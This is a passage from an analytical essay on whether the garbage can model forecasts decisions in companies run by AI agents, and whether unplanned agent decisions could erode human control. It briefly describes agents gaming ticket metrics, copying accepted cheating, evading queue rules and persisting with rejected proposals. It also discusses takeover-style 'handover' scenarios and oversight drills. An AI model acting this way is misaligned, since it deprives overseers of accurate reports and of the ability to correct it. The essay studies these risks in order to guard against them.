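| Problems solved, out of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, out of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Share of choices made by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |
| Periods each choice stayed open | 2.71 | 3.74 | 3.39 |

The difference between 62% and 60% was not statistically significant. The experiment's structure does not fully explain the match, because random choice under the same structure gave 42%. But the rule was no better than random choice at predicting how many choices people would make, and it was worse at predicting how long each would stay open. A forecaster could trust the simulation more for the mix of decision styles than for delays.

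Every group faced the same order of arrivals in all ten rounds, whereas Knudsen and colleagues describe the simulation's results as averages over random orders. This flaw in the comparison may explain some of the small differences.

Simulated groups that chose at random solved about twice as many problems as real people did, but no real groups were asked to choose at random. A likely reason is that random participants keep returning to difficult choices, while those who follow the rule abandon them whenever an easier one opens. In further simulations, groups solved more problems as more of their members went for the most difficult choice.

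Random choice's advantage over the 1972 rule may depend on how hard the problems were. In the program that Knudsen and colleagues printed, four participants supply 120 units of energy in ten periods and the 16 problems need at least 128, so no group could have solved them all. That makes the load heavier than any in the 1972 runs. When the load is light and both structures are unsegmented, the 1972 rule solves every problem, so random choice couldn't do better.

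Groups also did not improve over the ten rounds, even though the arrivals never changed. In interviews, participants said they had confused one another by changing their approach. AI agents with a written record of earlier rounds might do better, and a company could test this by running the same experiment with four copies of its agent.

The experiment tested only how participants move. Knudsen and colleagues built in the access rules, the energy and the movement of problems, and everyone had the same goal. People in a real department might move by the 1972 rule just as closely and still produce different results, because the department's problems don't move like the simulated ones or its managers have different goals.

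### Programmers, bugs and textbooks

*Organized Anarchies and the Network Dynamics of Decision Opportunities* (Lomi, Conaldi and Tonellato, 2012) studies a setting much closer to a department that works through tickets. It follows an open-source software project through a full release cycle, in which 135 contributors worked on 719 reported bugs. Contributors came and went as they liked, nobody assigned the bugs from above, and they wrote a large amount of code without explicit coordination.

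According to Glynn and colleagues' summary, the project had a core group of programmers and a larger group who moved from bug to bug. Hard bugs attracted fewer programmers, and bugs that already had many programmers attracted still more. Lomi and colleagues also found stable, unplanned local patterns in who worked on which bugs.

These results partly support the 1972 movement rule. Programmers avoided difficult work, as participants do when they look for the smallest deficit, and they herded to where others already were. But the stable core group doesn't fit the rule, under which participants all move together. If a department has a few agents that stay with one kind of work and many that move around, the forecaster should model them as two groups with different movement rules.

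Lomi and colleagues chose the project because it resembled an organized anarchy, so their study is weak evidence that the theory fits software projects in general. They also analysed records of a release cycle that had already ended. A model can describe past records well and still forecast badly, because the researcher knew the results when building it.

In a 1989 study of college textbook publishers, Levitt and Nass concluded that outside pressures made the publishers' decisions more regular than a garbage can process would suggest. Glynn and colleagues cite the same study as one in which researchers observed decisions by oversight and flight. So decisions inside a company can follow the theory while outside pressures keep their results predictable.

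An agent-run company may face similar pressures. If its auditors require a tested repair for every security fault, most security tickets may end in resolution even if the work on them is chaotic. A forecaster who predicted this from the audit rule alone would do as well as one who ran a simulation. It is therefore sensible to score forecasts for tickets covered by outside rules separately from the rest.

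In *Three Essays on Problem-Solving in Collaborative Open Productions*, Tonellato (2014) used 13 years of bug reports from the Apache web server project to examine how repeated collaboration and differences in expertise related to whether programmers resolved a bug. The thesis doesn't test garbage can forecasts, but it shows that a ticket system can supply the data for such a test.

### Does the theory fit every outcome?

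In *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*, Mucciaroni argues that the theory can fit any result and therefore predicts nothing. This criticism is aimed mainly at the version by the political scientist John Kingdon, who adapted the theory to government in 1984. In Kingdon's version, an issue reaches the government's agenda when people recognize a problem, a solution is available and the political climate is right.

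Mucciaroni points out that an issue can't be on the agenda unless an important decision maker considers it a problem, because the agenda consists by definition of the conditions that decision makers consider problems. Similarly, the political climate includes everyone with the power to keep an issue off the agenda, so any issue that gets on must have had a favourable climate. Kingdon's conditions are therefore met whatever the government does.

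The 1972 version can have the same problem. Resolution, oversight and flight cover every decision by definition, so an analyst can always label a decision after it happens. Bendor and colleagues complained that many applications of the theory do little more than apply such labels. The simulation has this problem too if the analyst sets its inputs after the decision. Its results for colleges range from none of the decisions solving a problem to all of them doing so, so an analyst who already knows the outcome can probably find inputs that produce it.

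The best reply is that the models rule out many results once someone fixes their inputs. With specialized access, the 1972 program can't produce any decisions by flight. In the laboratory, the forecast that people would make 60% of their choices by flight or oversight would have failed if they had made only 42% that way, as random participants did. Even Bendor and Shotts, two of the theory's best-known critics, have built garbage can models that make testable predictions.

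The charge therefore holds for the verbal theory when people apply it to past events, but not for a simulation with inputs chosen in advance. Knudsen and colleagues similarly argue that the verbal theory has limited power to predict because it is compatible with so many kinds of behaviour, while the computer model makes precise predictions. Mucciaroni's remedy is to define categories of problems, solutions and political conditions, then derive a separate hypothesis for each. A forecaster can do this with tickets, for example by predicting different results for security faults and complaints about design.

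Mucciaroni also doubts that problems and solutions arrive independently, because experts often develop a solution with a particular problem in mind. This objection may be stronger for AI agents, since one agent can report a fault and write the repair within a minute. A department can use its records to count how often that happens.

### Fixing the question and the date

To avoid fitting the theory to the results, the forecaster has to write everything down before the period begins. For the product group with 40 projects, the question might be:

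*Of the items that the group closes between 1 January and 31 March 2027, and that had a problem attached at any time, what share will leave all their problems unsolved?*

The answer should come on a fixed later date, such as 30 April, so that repairs have at least 30 days to fail. The forecaster should save the forecast with the program version, its inputs and starting values, and the evidence that the group is an organized anarchy. Without that evidence on record, the forecaster could easily explain away any bad forecast by deciding that the theory had never applied to this group.

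Managers who see the forecast may act on it and change the outcome. If they learn that 60% of items will probably be closed with their problems unsolved, they may assign more people to check closures, which would make the forecast wrong even if the method was sound. The forecaster can avoid this by giving a sealed copy to someone outside the group. If managers need the forecast to run the group, the forecaster should at least record what the managers changed because of it.

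The university forecasts also show why running the model twice is useful. The forecaster makes the forecast with expected inputs, then reruns the same program after the quarter with the inputs recorded in the logs. Suppose the forecast was 60%, the result is 45%, and the second run gives 46%. Then the model did well, but the forecaster misjudged the load or some other input. If the second run still gives 60%, better estimates of the inputs wouldn't have helped. Only the first run counts as a forecast, because the recorded inputs weren't available in time.

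### Coding closed tickets

People then have to decide what happened to each item, and its final status isn't enough to go on. The department can randomly sample 100 closed items and ask two people who haven't seen the forecast to code each one separately.

| What the records show | Code |
|---|---|
| The decision ended at least one attached problem, which has not returned by the scoring date | Resolution |
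| No problem was ever attached | Oversight |
| Problems were attached, but all had moved elsewhere unsolved before the item closed | Flight |
| A problem was still attached when the item closed, and the decision did not end any problem | Failed fix |

In the 1972 program, closing a choice always solves the problems attached to it, but a real agent can close a ticket as "fixed" while the fault remains. Coders limited to the three original styles would have to misclassify these cases.

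Some items need a rule in advance:

- If an agent closes a ticket as a duplicate, the decision is by flight, even if somebody solves the problem through the other ticket a day later. The coders credit the solution to the other ticket.
- If some problems leave and the decision solves the rest, it counts as a resolution, as it did in 1972, but the coders should also count the individual problems.
- If a customer stops complaining, the coders should check whether the fault has gone. The customer may simply have left.

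An agent's closing note on a ticket is weak evidence because the agent is describing its own work. A test that reproduces the original fault is much stronger evidence. Another agent can gather the ticket's history and run that test, but a person should assign the code.

If each item takes 15 minutes, each coder needs 25 hours for 100 items, which is a reasonable amount of time. A sample of 100 usually gives a share within about ten percentage points of the true one, and a sample of 400 would halve that error.

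The department should also list the items still open on 31 March. Agents could reduce failed fixes by leaving every difficult ticket open, and a score based only on closed items would make this look like an improvement.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is a simple way to compare forecasts. Each item's outcome is coded as 1 if the item left its problems unsolved and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all items, and lower is better.

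Suppose the model gives every item a 60% chance of leaving its problems unsolved, and the coders find that 45 of the 100 sampled items did. Suppose also that all 100 had a problem attached at some time, so the sample contains no decisions by oversight.

- For the 45 items, the squared error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- For the other 55, it is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.
- The score is (45 × 0.16 + 55 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.27.

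A baseline that gives every item a 50% chance scores 0.25, because its squared error is 0.25 whatever the outcome. It beats the model without using any information about the department.

Even when coders disagree, it may still be clear whether the model or the baseline forecasts better. If the two coders can't agree on ten items, the number left unsolved might be anywhere from 40 to 50. The model would then score between 0.28 and 0.26, and the baseline would do better in either case.

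When every item gets the same probability, *p*, and a share *s* of items leave their problems unsolved, the score can be split into two parts:

Brier score = *s*(1 − *s*) + (*p* − *s*)²

Here the first part is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475, the lowest score possible for a forecast that treats all the items alike. The second part, the penalty for getting the overall share wrong, is 0.0225 for the model and 0.0025 for the baseline.

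A forecaster can do better by giving different probabilities to different kinds of items. Suppose 60 of the items involve one project and 40 involve several. The model gives each single-project item a 40% chance of leaving its problems unsolved and each multi-project item a 90% chance, which still averages 60%. Problems actually go unsolved in 15 of the 60 single-project items and 30 of the 40 multi-project items.

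| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model, 60% for every item | 0.27 |
| Baseline, 50% for every item | 0.25 |
| Model, 40% for one project and 90% for several | 0.21 |
| Baseline, last quarter's rates of 25% and 70% | 0.19 |

The more detailed forecast easily beats a guess of 50% because it correctly identifies where problems get stuck, even though its overall share is as wrong as before. But copying last quarter's rates for the two kinds of item would have done even better, without any theory. Those rates are therefore the right baseline, since 50% is too easy to beat.

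Last quarter's record is hard to beat when nothing changes. The theory should be most useful when something does, such as when a company doubles its agents or lets complaints go to any project. The old rates then come from a department that worked differently, but the forecaster can put the new access rules into the simulation. The best test would change the rules for 20 randomly chosen projects and leave the other 20 as they were. The theory has helped if the model forecasts the difference between the two groups better than last quarter's record does.

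One good quarter is not enough to show that the model beats the baseline. The 100 items come from the same department, with the same inputs, so they are closer to one test of the model than to 100. If ten similar tickets come from one fault, the estimate of the share is also less precise than it would be with 100 independent items. A company could run the test in ten departments with little contact between them. If the model had no real advantage and an even chance of beating the baseline in each department, it would do so in nine or more of them only about 1% of the time.

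### Results that would count against the theory

Forecasts can be compared by their Brier scores, but a model can score worse than another because one of its inputs was poor. Some results would be harder to dismiss in a department that had passed the check for an organized anarchy.

| Result in the department | What a forecaster would expect from the theory |
|---|---|
| Most solved problems are solved through the first ticket they were attached to | The first choice a problem is attached to seldom solves it |
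| Similar contracts get the same treatment in busy and quiet weeks | Timing and workload affect which problems a decision solves |
| Problems double while available effort stays the same, but decisions take no longer | A heavier load slows decisions down |
| Flight is just as common after software ties each complaint to one queue | Specialized access makes flight impossible |
| Managers' written priorities predict results better than who and what was present | The mix of people, problems and solutions matters more |
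| Agents build nearly every tool the department adopts after somebody reports the problem | Many solutions exist before anyone has a use for them |

The forecaster should write down in advance an exception to the result about load. A department with unsegmented access and specialized decisions could have twice as many problems without slowing down, as in the 1972 simulation runs, and the theory would still pass the test.

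If flight continues after the company ties each complaint to one queue, researchers can check the logs to see whether the software enforced the rule. Agents may have got around it by closing a complaint and opening a new one with different wording. In that case, access was never specialized, and the result is evidence of a flaw in the company's controls rather than in the theory.

Frequent failed fixes would be evidence against the 1972 simulation and would make it a poor tool for that department. They would not necessarily be evidence against the verbal theory, in which a decision can leave a problem unsolved for many reasons.

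A high share of decisions that solve problems shouldn't by itself count against the model, even though the theory is best known for decisions that solve nothing. In the 1972 results, 65% of decisions solved a problem when the load was light and access was specialized. If the forecaster had entered those conditions and forecast 65%, a result of 20% would count against the model.

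## Whether unplanned decisions add up to a loss of human control

Coding closed tickets reveals how many decisions solved a problem. It doesn't reveal whether a thousand such decisions, none of them important alone, have changed who is in charge. The argument that they could has five premises:

1. Agents' output grows faster than human attention.
2. More decisions therefore close without a person having considered them.
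3. Some of those decisions change permissions, defaults and routines.
4. Reversing these changes becomes costly.
5. People keep their formal authority but lose influence over what happens.

The insurer whose agents pay car claims below £2,000 could go through all five steps. Suppose that after a hailstorm, large claims arrive faster than the staff can handle them. One agent proposes raising the limit to £3,000, another approves the change overnight, and the backlog disappears. When two claims handlers leave, the company doesn't replace them. People no longer settle claims between £2,000 and £3,000, though nobody at the company ever decided that they should stop. A year later, the head of claims still has the authority to lower the limit, but doing so would send 400 extra claims a month to the one remaining handler.

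Even if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all five are true would be only about a third. The evidence is also stronger for some premises than for others.

### How far the garbage can model goes

Agents' output is clearly growing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. But an engineer who asks for a change, reads it and accepts it has considered it, whoever wrote the code. A company can also hire reviewers or limit proposals, so the first premise describes what happens if nobody acts.

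The garbage can model can't establish that premise, because the forecaster sets the number of problems and the available energy. It gives some support to the second premise, since a heavier load generally led to more decisions by flight and oversight. But people may still have considered those decisions. The committee that bought the expense software, for example, discussed it at length and still decided by flight.

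The calculation of the reviewed share supports the second premise more directly. The best evidence against that premise is that Agarwal and colleagues found human review of agents' code rising in public projects.

The 1972 simulation does not cover the third and fourth premises. Cohen and colleagues fixed the access structure and the decision structure before each run, and nothing during the run could change them. They compared organizations with different structures and left out "the dynamics produced by organizational learning". A simulated organization that makes all its decisions by oversight therefore ends with the same permissions it had at the start.

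The verbal theory is more compatible with the third premise. Cohen and colleagues wrote that real structures come from a mixture of deliberate planning, learning and imitation. An unplanned decision could become part of the structure if people or agents learned from it or copied it, but showing that this happens would require evidence from elsewhere.

### Decisions that change the rules

Suppose a department closes 2,000 tickets a quarter and 2% of them change a permission, a default or a routine. If people examine half of those 40 changes, the other 20 take effect without review, which adds up to 80 a year. These few tickets matter disproportionately because a new refund limit affects every later claim, whereas a wrong refund affects one customer.

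The records from Bashi AI show how a routine can change without a decision. Nobody amended the company's approval rule, but an agent came to give many of the approvals. Vaid's experiments suggest that new routines can also spread by imitation, since agents copied cheating that they had seen accepted.

In other cases, people changed the default themselves, like the users who turned on automatic approval before their agents damaged files. Each user made one deliberate decision that removed hundreds of later ones. These cases fit the argument's conclusion better than its third premise, because the users knowingly gave up the review.

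These cases make the third premise plausible, but they come from one small company, an experiment about cheating and a collection of mishaps. None gives a rate a forecaster could apply to another department.

### The cost of going back

A change becomes harder to reverse as other work comes to depend on it. Suppose undoing a new default takes one hour on the first day, and each week five more changes come to rely on it, each needing half an hour of repair. After *w* weeks, the reversal takes 1 + 2.5*w* hours. If the department would spend at most 20 hours on going back, reversal stops being worthwhile after about eight weeks. A manager who checks defaults once a quarter may not find this one until after that point.

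Agents can also make decisions easier to reverse. If they cut the repair time for each dependent change to a tenth, reversing a decision remains worthwhile for 76 weeks. Even PocketOS got its deleted database back. The fourth premise is therefore weak for changes to software that a company has backed up.

The case that unplanned decisions reduce human control is stronger for people's skills and jobs. The insurer can restore the £2,000 limit in a minute, but it can't get back two experienced claims handlers. Reviewers' skills may also fade, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, and some firms may stop training people in work they expect to automate.

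How much control people eventually keep depends on how often they take decisions back. Let *h* be the share of kinds of decision that still require a person. Each quarter, a fraction *a* of these lose the requirement, and people restore it for a fraction *b* of the rest:

next quarter's *h* = *h*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *h*)*b*

In the long run, *h* settles at *b* / (*a* + *b*). The table starts from 100% and assumes that 5% of the remaining requirements disappear each quarter.

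| Share restored each quarter | After 3 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 51% | 50% |
| 1% | 56% | 24% | 17% |
| None | 54% | 13% | 0% |

The rates are invented, but they illustrate a forecasting problem. After three years, a department that will eventually keep half of its human decisions looks much like one that will eventually keep none, so a forecaster would learn more by counting restorations than by watching the total.

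Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, models in more detail how misdirected attention could make recovery impossible. In the model, visible crises pull experts away from long-term work until institutions can no longer challenge the AI systems they rely on. This takes 15 to 20 years in Sahoo's simulation, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures are not forecasts, because the simulation runs on assumed equations and uses no measurements from real institutions.

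### Authority without influence

The fifth premise is the hardest to test, because a person who approves everything may have lost control or may simply agree. A manager could accept 99% of an agent's proposals because they are good and still be fully in charge, as long as a refusal would have changed the outcome.

The insurer's head of claims could test whether their authority is real by lowering the limit for one month, which would send more claims to human handlers. If the handlers settle the extra claims, the authority is real. If a backlog forces the limit back up within a week, the head of claims can change the limit but has little influence over who settles claims. An organization where nobody ever refuses an agent's proposal has no evidence about whether anyone could.

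### Competition and institutions that need people less

The best-known account of a gradual loss of control is based on incentives rather than timing. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they can't work without human participation. Workers produce most of what the economy sells, and consumers buy most of it. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them.

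Once AI can do these jobs more cheaply, competition pushes institutions to use people less. Suppose a manufacturer has a human buyer approve each choice of supplier, which takes two days, while a rival's agent decides in minutes and gets better prices. The manufacturer must drop the approval or lose business. Dropping it may be a careful, well-informed decision that is correct for the company, and every firm in the industry could do the same without making any decision by oversight.

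As people become less necessary, institutions have less reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent. In the milder version, people stay rich but control less and less of what happens. In the extreme version, they struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities in an economy that no longer needs them.

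The usual remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people become more dependent on a government that has less need of them. Companies can also use their profits to influence politics and culture, which makes it easier to replace more people.

This mechanism supplies much of what the garbage can argument lacks. It gives changes a consistent direction and explains why a company wouldn't reverse them, since going back would make it less competitive. But it doesn't depend on the first two premises. A company could review every proposal its agents make and still gradually hand its business over to them, because each step is profitable.

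Kulveit and colleagues use mainly economic reasoning and historical comparisons to make a case for what could happen. They do not measure companies or governments losing influence in this way.

### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay of rough notes, is the fullest published criticism of the scenario. It argues that the convincing versions either depend on AI systems not doing what people want or end with a few people holding most of the power. If people no longer earn wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are also people. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn, so some people would keep power even if most lost it.

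The essay also doubts that the heads of a few governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control. They are few enough to coordinate, and if AI systems are reliable, they could advise these leaders truthfully and warn them. The essay puts the chance of everyone losing power despite reliable AI at about a tenth of the chance of either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from unreliable AI.

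Kulveit replied in a comment on the essay that an institution's AI systems may serve the institution rather than the person at its head. Britain, for example, still collects taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say over them. Property rights and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them, so people who rely on capital income depend more on the state. Someone who loses all their savings may survive if they can still work, but may not if they lived entirely on investments.

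The essay's author replied by asking why officials wouldn't see the change coming and adjust the AI systems' goals. Another reader objected to the royal comparison on historical grounds. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British monarchs gave up powers after seeing what had happened to others. The example therefore supports the fifth premise, because a title can outlast influence by centuries, but it is poor evidence that people lose power without noticing.

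A different objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake if AI systems are more competent and less selfish than people. This objection questions whether human control is worth keeping without disputing the prediction that people will lose it. A forecaster can leave that question to others but should record whether people chose to give up control.

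The essay also proposes dealing with problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have more capable AI to help. That would be sensible if reversal stayed easy. Otherwise, the early figures can be misleading, as in the first three years of the table above. The essay then makes the best case it can for the other side, in which people come to prefer AI that flatters them and hides bad news. It describes this case as more convincing than expected, but the outcome as still unlikely.

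Sociologists would expect people to fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include only feedback that makes the danger worse. People also organize, protest, pass laws and change their minds, and these reactions could slow the process, reverse it or cause a sudden break. In Jedlička's view, people decide whether to act on the possibilities that technology creates.

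The criticism is fair about the overall direction of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but the paper does consider whether states, markets and cultures could correct one another, and concludes that the corrections may fail or backfire. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. Human review of agents' code did rise in projects where maintainers could refuse work, which is a small example of a correction that happened.

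### Why disorder also scatters the agents' influence

Unplanned decisions don't necessarily add up to a loss of human control. Suppose a company makes 100 unplanned changes a year, each moving one kind of decision from people to agents or back. If each change is independent and equally likely to go either way, the expected net change is zero, with a standard deviation of √100 = 10. After four years, or 400 changes, it is only 20.

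A slight bias in one direction matters much more. If 60% of the changes favour agents, the expected net movement is 20 decisions after 100 changes and 80 after 400. This movement grows in proportion to the number of changes, while the random scatter grows only with its square root. Disorder alone is therefore unlikely to give either agents or people lasting control. For example, an agent that gains access to a system on Monday may lose it on Thursday because another agent has tidied up the permissions.

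This protection is weaker if agents behave alike. If the 100 changes come in ten groups of ten, and the changes within each group all go in the same direction because agents copy one another, the standard deviation rises from 10 to about 32. A company that uses one model everywhere can therefore expect larger accidental swings than one whose agents differ.

### Telling timing from incentives

Competition is one possible source of a consistent push towards agents, and timing can be another, because agents work all night and people don't. A proposal to skip human approval can pass at any hour, while a proposal to restore it may have to wait for a person who wants it. Control would then drift towards agents even at a company that saved nothing by the change.

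| What to observe | If timing causes the drift | If incentives cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers get more free time | People take decisions back | Agents keep the decisions |
| The decisions that people lose | Those that came up when people were busy | Those where removing people saves most |
| Rivals remove human approval | No change | The company soon follows |

The most useful test is whether people take back decisions from agents when they have time to spare. The product group with 40 projects could give 20 randomly chosen projects extra hours of human review for two quarters, under a rule that managers save no money by leaving the hours unused. If people in those projects take back many more decisions than people in the others, a shortage of attention was the main cause. If managers have the hours and still leave the decisions to agents, incentives or satisfaction with the results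 are more likely causes.

The two causes can also work together. Competition may be why the company has so few reviewers. The drift would then look like an accident of timing within each department, but it would result from the budget. The forecaster should therefore find out who set the reviewers' hours and why. Adding hours only for an experiment would not solve a shortage caused by competition.

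A company can fix a problem of timing on its own, for example by letting permission changes take effect only during working hours, but a problem of competition is harder to fix alone because rivals that don't follow its example will gain an advantage. That is why Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination.

### How a few attentive people can steer

People can control when an organization makes decisions. In the department with 40 rule changes a quarter, a manager could send them all to a weekly meeting, which would consider about three at a time. People can't examine every ticket, but they may well be able to examine every rule change. This answers the third premise directly if software can recognize such changes. The software would catch a new refund limit more reliably than it would a habit that agents have picked up from one another.

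Cohen and March offered broader advice in *Leadership and Ambiguity* (1974), a study of American college presidents. They argued that a leader in an organized anarchy can gain influence by understanding how attention works. Their tactics include these:

- *Spend time.* Most people have little time for any one decision, so somebody who prepares for it and turns up has unusual influence.
- *Persist.* A proposal that loses today may win next month, when different people are in the room. If it has a 20% chance each time, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of passing at least once.
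- *Overload the system.* Opponents can fight only a few proposals at once, so a leader who brings many will get some of them through.
- *Provide garbage cans.* A leader can open a discussion of long-term priorities to draw unrelated complaints away from a decision that matters.
- *Exchange status for substance.* A leader who lets others take the credit can often get the desired result.
- *Interpret history.* Whoever writes the minutes can influence what people later believe they decided.

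These tactics suggest that a few attentive people could steer an agent-run company without reviewing most of its work. But several of the tactics depend on having more time than everyone else, and agents have far more time than any college president. An agent could resubmit a rejected proposal every hour or send 200 proposals overnight. It could also write the closing notes that later agents treat as history. It might do all this without planning to gain influence, because its instructions reward completed work. If important people had the least energy, as in one of the 1972 model's distributions, the leader's disadvantage would be even greater.

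The tactics that rely on authority are harder for agents to use. A manager can cancel a meeting, freeze a project or rule that agents can't resubmit a proposal for 90 days after a person rejects it. Such a rule limits agents' ability to persist with a proposal but still lets people do so. It works only if the software recognizes a reworded proposal as the same one.

### Delegation that people can take back

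A person can rely on an agent without losing control. Someone who hires an accountant gives up many decisions but can still see the books and dismiss the accountant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, similarly treats deference to AI as neither harmful in itself nor proof of disempowerment. It ties the harm to effects such as a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really the person's own.

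The paper examines individual cases, and it describes the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* as more permanent, structural and pervasive than those. A forecaster shouldn't treat a large number of people who follow an AI's advice as evidence that society has lost control.

The insurer can revoke its delegation to agents only if it has somebody who can settle claims, records that this person can understand, and enough money to slow down for a while. A contractual right to switch off the agents is of little use if claims would go unpaid the next day. The insurer's ability to revoke the delegation therefore depends on its staff and systems as well as its legal rights, and it can change even if the contract stays the same.

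### A handover that people argue about

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about a much more deliberate transfer of power. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Mills also quoted earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, along with his view that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decided worse.

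Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI also defended human agency. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused rivals of "vibes-based" positioning (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

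Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that despite the denial, it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders. All these companies sell AI and have reason to reassure the public, so their statements about control are weak evidence of what will happen.

If a handover of control were deliberate, somebody would propose it, others would object, and a legislature or board could refuse. The insurer's staff might all have voted against letting agents settle large claims, but nobody asked them, because the idea came up as a way to clear a backlog.

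Castro notes that in this dispute, whether AI should govern people is becoming hard to separate from whether it should do more of their work. The five-premise argument shows why. Settling a claim is a task, but deciding which claims need a person is part of running the company. An organization could approve AI only for tasks and still hand it decisions about running the company through hundreds of small changes.

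Some people expect control to pass to AI without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" in the industry and says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes somebody at a large AI laboratory who disliked the idea of rule by AI but could see no other option after superintelligence. Such resignation could help bring the outcome about, since people who think it is inevitable have little reason to try to prevent it.

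*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan that would last. On this view, every alternative is at least as bad as a handover, except not building superintelligent AI. If Mowshowitz is right about the companies, a handover could happen by default even though their leaders sincerely oppose it.

Timing could affect government decisions too. Ball's essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) gives the example of a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that AI systems found in October. Ball expects urgent matters like this to overlap, and much AI policy to be made in the midst of them. That is close to a garbage can process, in which a rule about AI depends partly on which emergency legislators are discussing when they meet. This is one executive's prediction, but a forecaster could test it by checking whether similar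 proposals fare differently in calm and busy months.

### Indicators that a firm or regulator could track

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These figures would show how much people have delegated. A firm also needs to know whether people could take the work back, and it should track that separately.

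| Premise | Indicator | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Output outgrows attention | Agents' proposals per hour of human review | The ratio keeps rising |
| Decisions close unconsidered | Reviewed share, with a separate figure for rule changes | People examine a falling share of rule changes |
| Decisions change the rules | Permissions, defaults and routines that changed without a person's decision | Most changes widen what agents may do |
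| Reversal becomes costly | Hours needed to undo a random sample of changes, and staff who can do the work without agents | Hours rise while qualified staff decline |
| People lose influence | Human instructions that still hold 30 days later | More of them lapse or agents work around them |

A firm can run a regular drill to measure how hard its rule changes are to reverse. Each quarter, staff choose 20 recent changes at random and undo them in a test copy of the system. If one change in ten has become impossible to undo, the drill has about an 88% chance of including at least one. A second drill could have people run a function without its agents for a day, which would quickly show the insurer whether one claims handler is enough.

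A firm can plant errors to test whether human review still affects outcomes. Suppose it puts 20 flawed proposals into the queue every six months, with a safeguard that stops them from taking effect. Reviewers catch 18 in January and 9 in July, but their overall approval rate stays the same, so the ordinary records would not show the decline.

A regulator could ask larger firms for the results of these drills and the amount their agents spend without supervision, then compare firms in the same industry. If human involvement at a firm falls soon after a competitor reduces its own, incentives are probably the cause. If it falls mainly at firms with overloaded reviewers and recovers when they hire more, timing is the better explanation.

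The reviewed share alone would make a bad legal target, because a firm could raise it by having staff click through proposals faster. A regulator that sets a minimum share should also require the planted-error test.
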